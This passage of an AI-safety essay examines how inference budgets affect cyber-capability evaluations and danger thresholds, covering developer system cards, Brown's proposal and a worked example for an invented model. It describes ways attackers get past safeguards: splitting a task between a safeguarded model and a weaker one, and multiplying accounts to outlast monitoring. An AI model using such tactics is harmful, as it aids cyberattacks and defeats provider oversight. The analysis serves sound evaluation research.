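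A likely explanation is that extra tokens help a model use skills it already has. On an easier task, the smaller model has most of the skills it needs and more room to improve, so extra tokens can help it catch up. On a harder task, it may lack a necessary skill, and more tokens can't replace the missing training. Even when extra tokens help, they can substitute for training only up to a point, since scores in his data levelled off or fell once models used enough tokens. Two models are a small sample, and the comparison across many models doesn't separate the effect of more training from that of better training methods. The factor of 25 is therefore a rough average, and could be far too low for a difficult cyberattack.

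### The skill of the people who build the set-up

None of these units measures the work of the people who choose the prompts, write the agent software and decide which leads to follow. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) separate the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of running it. In one experiment, they spent $2.71 on an automatic search for better prompts and examples, which cut the running cost of a question-answering agent by 53%. Compared with a standard method that had almost no fixed cost, the search paid for itself after about 1,300 questions.

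A fixed cost of H spread over n successes adds H/n to the cost of each. Suppose software that an expert builds for $90,000 reduces the cost of a break-in from $1,000 to $100. The software pays for itself after 100 break-ins, so a gang with thousands of targets would invest in it, but someone with a single target wouldn't. A test that uses the software but counts only the cost of tokens will give $100 per break-in for both attackers.

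Pricing the expert's time solves only part of the problem. A novice may not know what software to build or whom to hire, so he may be unable to carry out the attack even with $90,000. Irregular warns that novices face higher costs than a test suggests, while a skilled group with better tools may face lower ones. These costs can also fall suddenly once someone publishes good agent software that others can use for free.

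Human judgement during the search is even harder to count. OpenAI describes multi-day searches for flaws in widely used software, in which GPT-5.5 worked under supervision and changed direction along the way. Its main weakness was deciding which leads deserved more effort. An experienced hacker could make that decision in a minute, using almost no tokens or money, and save millions of tokens of fruitless work.

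## Which budget should decide whether a danger threshold is crossed

A capability curve shows how a model's success rises with spending, but a developer has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether the model needs extra safeguards. That decision can depend on which budget the developer uses, and safety policies rarely specify one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The definition doesn't limit the number of attempts, the time or the cost.

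### What developers test and disclose

In 2025, one developer reported its results on hacking challenges as pass@30 and another as pass@12. If a model solves a challenge in 2% of its attempts, its pass@30 is 45% and its pass@12 is 22%, so the same model would have scored about twice as high in one company's documents as in the other's.

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the same public benchmarks, but still with different budgets. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and counts how many of 16 steps towards full control it achieves on each. Both companies make five attempts per flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines the steps from all five and gives full marks if any attempt gains full control. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 calculates a score of the same name from three of the five attempts,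 chosen at random. A model that gains full control in 30% of its attempts has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in five.

Anthropic also gives the average for single attempts and the number of complete successes (222 in 410 runs), which makes its result easier to interpret. In half of the runs, the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped before the 300-turn limit. This raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 steps.

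The two companies differ more on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws that a model has to turn into working exploits. OpenAI limits output tokens but not time, and plots success against output tokens. Anthropic gives results for time limits of two and six hours. A time limit favours a model that writes quickly, and Anthropic offers a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In that mode, an agent that spends most of its time writing could do nearly five hours' work in a two-hour test.

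OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks that involve analysing programs without their source code, come closest to a full account of the budget. The company reports pass@1 and pass@4, and adds up the tokens used in all four attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at pass@4, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens.

In its expert-led tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task) to attack a browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI gives no token count or cost for these runs. If all 64 subagents worked throughout, the 41 hours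 on the browser amount to 109 days of work by one agent.

The same system card reports tests by Irregular in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but never broke into a fully hardened target. The difference from OpenAI's own tests may be due to OpenAI's larger effort, or to different targets and tools. If a threshold has no stated budget, it is unclear which of these results a developer should rely on.

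Evaluators can also reduce budgets for convenience. To test whether Astra could improve other models, OpenAI used a shortened benchmark that allows five hours per task instead of ten. OpenAI was more thorough in its jailbreak tests, where it measured how often the model's refusals held as an attacker made more attempts, and counted the model as safe only if it withstood every attempt.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organisations differ in their attempt budgets, judges and threat models, and recommends that testers fix the attempt budget in advance. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers describe their elicitation, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the comparison with human performance, and what result would have changed their conclusion.

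Developers often don't say what result would cross a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which 27 of 32 participants thought they couldn't have completed their task in 16 hours without the model. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't cross the next biological threshold, but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed it.

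### What the rules say

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses the attacker's resources. Under its safety chapter, signatories should match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically achieve, for example by adjusting test-time compute. The Code leaves developers to decide which people to consider and how much those people could spend.

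Other rules depend on the compute used in training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* points out that the EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that a US executive order (since rescinded) used 10<sup>26</sup>, and that California's law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. None of these thresholds changes when a user spends a thousand times more on running the model. Ruiloba Portilla adds that developers now build smaller models and train them for longer than would be best if only training mattered, because this makes them cheaper to run. The thresholds still have some use because the best results require a lot of training, but they are a poor guide to what a particular attacker could do.

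The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that the consequences depend on how the extra compute is used. If developers use it to produce better training data, a new model can be both powerful and cheap to run. If users have to pay for it each time they run the model, the first very capable systems will be expensive, few people will be able to run many copies, and stolen weights will be worth less to a thief who lacks computing power. A spending-based threshold makes more sense in the second case.

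### Noam Brown's proposal

In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) calls current safety evaluations "broken". He says testers typically spend less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. Some newer tests, such as AISI's runs on Zero Energy, cost more, but not enough to narrow the gap much.

In an interview for the podcast No Priors, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown explains that developers designed many of their safety policies around the time of ChatGPT, when extra spending improved results little. GPT-3 could do hardly more with $10 million than with $10, so a policy could refer to a model's capability without naming a budget. Testers also can't wait until performance stops rising, because a recent model with suitable software can keep improving for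 weeks.

Brown wants developers to publish curves of performance against compute, project them to budgets too large to test, and state in their safety policies which budget counts. In particular, he has asked for policies that cover "realistic high-compute use". To make the projection, he suggests measuring how quickly a model improves up to, say, 100 million tokens and extending the trend, though he acknowledges that there has been little research on this. According to the slides, the only way to be certain what an agent can do in a month is to run it for a month. Brown takes no position on whether developers should release such models anyway.

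Expensive tests would also give early warning. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the slower rates that Ruiloba Portilla estimated, this 10,000-fold fall would take two to three years. Even if costs fall as fast as Brown suggests, defenders would have some time to prepare, provided somebody has paid for the test.

Google's Gemini 3 shows why the budget matters for deciding what counts as a new model. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on one of the ARC puzzle tests, while a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost. Google had published a separate model card for an earlier version of Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. If Deep Think is essentially the ordinary model with more compute, then on Brown's view the assessment of the ordinary model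 should already have covered it. A user who can write the right software could spend 100 times as much on Gemini 3 Pro without waiting for Google to sell the result.

### The case for the largest affordable budget

Brown's comparison with a state suggests a simple rule: judge a model at the largest budget that a plausible attacker could afford. The argument for it goes like this:

1. A danger threshold should show when a model would enable someone to cause severe harm if nothing stopped him.
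2. Whether he succeeds depends on how much he spends as well as on the model.
3. Some plausible attackers can spend far more than testers usually do.
4. A model's failure on a small budget doesn't show that it would fail on theirs.
5. Missing a dangerous capability is much worse than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.
6. Testers should therefore use the largest budget that a plausible attacker could afford.

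AISI's capability curves are good evidence for the second and fourth premises, at least in hacking. The fifth is a judgement about harms, and it is easier to accept for pathogens than for minor fraud. Safeguards also do harm, because they block defenders as well as attackers.

The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. An attacker with $10 million has other ways of doing harm, and the premises don't show that the model would make a difference to him, or that it makes the most difference at the largest budget.

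### Objections and replies

With an unlimited budget, every model would cross the danger threshold, and the rule would classify them all as dangerous. But $10 million buys only 250 billion tokens at Anthropic's November 2026 price of $40 per million output tokens. That is far too few to write even a short working exploit by random typing, and Brown's example of GPT-3 suggests that it wouldn't have made a weak language model dangerous either. The problem remains for tasks that simple guessing can solve, so on those tasks testers have to subtract what a search without the model would achieve.

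Projections are a more serious problem. Suppose that a model succeeds 5% of the time on a $100 budget, and that each 25-fold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points, as in AISI's example. The projected success rate at $10 million is 94%. If each increase after the first adds 12.5 points instead of 25, it is 62%, and if later increases add nothing, it is 30%. A tester who has only measured the curve up to $2,500 can't tell which of these projections is right.

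Testers can reduce the uncertainty by spending $100,000 on a few of the most important tasks, so that they only have to project to a budget 100 times larger. AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, so testers can also estimate the cost of a long attack from shorter ones, if they have reason to think the model could carry it out at all.

If the projected range is still wide, a developer can act as if the model has reached a danger level it can't rule out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and concluded on 1 September that the model had reached it. But if projections are always too wide to rule anything out, every new model will count as dangerous and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them.

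The threshold is supposed to determine whether safeguards are necessary, so a developer that chooses a small test budget because its safeguards stop large-scale misuse has assumed the answer in advance. Providers might defend a small budget by saying that no customer could spend $10 million on cyberattacks unnoticed, because providers can limit accounts, block suspicious requests and check who their customers are. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model as Fable, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and as Mythos, to organisations it has approved.

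It is better to test the model without the limits first, then estimate what an attacker could do despite them. Suppose monitoring catches 1% of attempts and closes the account each time. An account then lasts 100 attempts on average, and an attacker with 50 accounts gets about 5,000 attempts. The protection depends on how hard it is to open another account.

Attackers can also divide the work between models. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to misuse Fable 5.1, but never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and giving the decisive steps to a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable.

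A provider has no such control over a model whose weights are public or stolen. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which costs tens of dollars to rent. The attacker could use that time for repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts, a better workflow or further training on the model's own successes. This improved an agent's results on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% over its starting level. A budget that counts only attempts is therefore too narrow for open models, because an attacker can also use computing time to change the model.

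Hiring people or using an older model may be cheaper than using the new model. If a criminal can buy the same break-in from a human hacker for half the price, the new model adds little danger, even if it scores well. Testers can account for this by comparing the new model with the best alternative at the same budget. In the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, participants made a rough comparison of this kind by estimating what they could have done in the same 16 hours without the model, although their guesses are weaker evidence than a control group would be.

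This comparison weakens the case for always using the largest budget. A state with $10 million can already hire excellent hackers, so the model may improve its prospects less than a small gang's.

### Budgets for different attackers

The separate thresholds for online and offline password guessing suggest a similar division for AI models. Money helps an attacker little against a live system with good alarms, but it largely determines how many attempts they can make on their own copy of the software.

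The comparison breaks down between the two thresholds. Few password attacks stop there, but attackers who use AI models have all sorts of budgets, so each fall in the price of an attack brings it within reach of more people. Testers therefore need several budgets, such as these:

| Attacker | Assumed budget | Output tokens at $40 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | 25 million |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | 2.5 billion |
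| State | $10 million | 250 billion |

Only the state's budget comes from Brown. The other two are round numbers for illustration, and the last column leaves out the cost of input tokens.

The number of targets matters as much as the total budget. A criminal group with $100,000 has $100 per target if it attacks 1,000 companies, but it can spend the full amount on one company if it wants that company's files. The number of attackers matters too. Ten thousand individuals with $1,000 each have as much money in total as a state with $10 million. If each individual has a 0.1% chance of success, about ten of them will succeed. A developer that considered only one individual would miss this.

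### A worked report for an invented model

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its new model, G, can break into a common type of company server. Before testing, it decides that G crosses the threshold if, compared with the best alternative at the same cost, it does either of two things: raise an attacker's chance of breaking into a chosen server by at least 25 percentage points, or add at least ten break-ins to a campaign against many servers. The testers build 40 different servers of this type and report the following:

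| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Curve | 2.8% of single attempts succeed; pass@10 is 19%; pass@50 is 43% (17 of 40 servers) |
| Cutoff | $100 per attempt, 50 attempts per server |
| Verifier | The agent must retrieve a random secret, and its exploit must also work on a fresh copy of the server; a person reads the first success on each |
| Stopping rule | An attempt ends at success or at the cutoff; all 50 attempts go ahead even after a success |
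| Dependence | Every attempt starts fresh; the testers spread attempts over several days and found no sign that successes clustered on particular days |
| Uncertainty | With 40 servers, the 95% range is about 11–28% for pass@10 and 27–59% for pass@50 |
| Baseline | An older model and hired experts, each with the same money as G |
| Projection | Two fitted curves, for 1,000 and 100,000 attempts |

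The test costs up to $200,000, or $5,000 per server. This covers the individual's budget of ten attempts, but not the group's 1,000 or the state's 100,000, so the testers have to project the results for the two larger budgets.

They fit the results in two ways. The beta fit assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, so G can break into every server given enough attempts. The ceiling fit assumes that G can never break into 40% of the servers with attempts of this length.

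| Attempts per server | Beta fit | Ceiling fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 19% |
| 50 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 60% |

The fits agree closely wherever the testers have data, so the data can't show which is right. The testers report both and compare them with the alternatives:

| Attacker and aim | Budget per server | With G | Best alternative | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
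| Individual, one server | $1,000 | 19–20% | 4% | No |
| Criminal group, one server | $100,000 | 59–75% | 30% | Yes |
| Criminal group, 1,000 servers | $100 | 25–30 servers | 5 servers | Yes |
| State, one server | $10 million | 60–94% | 90% | No |
| State, 500 servers | $20,000 | about 280–305 servers | 60 servers | Yes |

Even at the top of the uncertainty range, the individual's chance of success is 28%, just below the 29% needed to cross the threshold. If he doesn't care which server he breaks into, he does better by trying each of ten servers once, which gives him about a 25% chance of breaking into at least one.

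The verdict for the group with one target is uncertain in the other direction. Both fits are above the 55% it needs, but 40 servers are too few to exclude a true figure below that. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed because the results don't rule out a crossing.

G adds almost nothing for a state with a single target, because the state's experts would probably succeed without it. But those experts can't attack 500 servers at once for the same money, so G makes a large difference in a campaign of that size. The estimates for both campaigns are averages, and the true numbers could be far higher or lower if all the servers run the same software.

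These verdicts assume that the attacker has a copy of the server to practise on. If the attacker has to work on the live system, and each failure carries a 10% risk of being stopped for good, the beta fit gives the state only about a 17% chance of breaking into a chosen server. The individual, with $9,999,000 less to spend, has about a 14% chance.

The testers also check whether their $100 cutoff was too low. They give G one $1,000 run on each of the 23 servers it never broke into, and it breaks into three. Under the beta fit, ten more attempts capped at $100 on each server would have broken into about one of them. Three successes could be luck, but they suggest that an attacker who can afford longer runs might do better than either fit predicts. The developer should therefore test runs longer than these before relying on the ceiling of 60%.

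Finally, the developer considers limiting each customer to $5,000 of this kind of work. If the limit works, the criminal group gets 50 attempts at its chosen server and a 43% chance of success, only 13 points more than the 30% it would have without G. But the group still has $95,000 to spend on the alternatives. If these succeeded independently of G, the group's overall chance would be about 60%, again over the threshold. If they fail on the same servers as G, its chance would stay close to 43%. To find out whether the limit is enough, the testers have to run G and the older model on the same servers and see how often one succeeds where the other fails.
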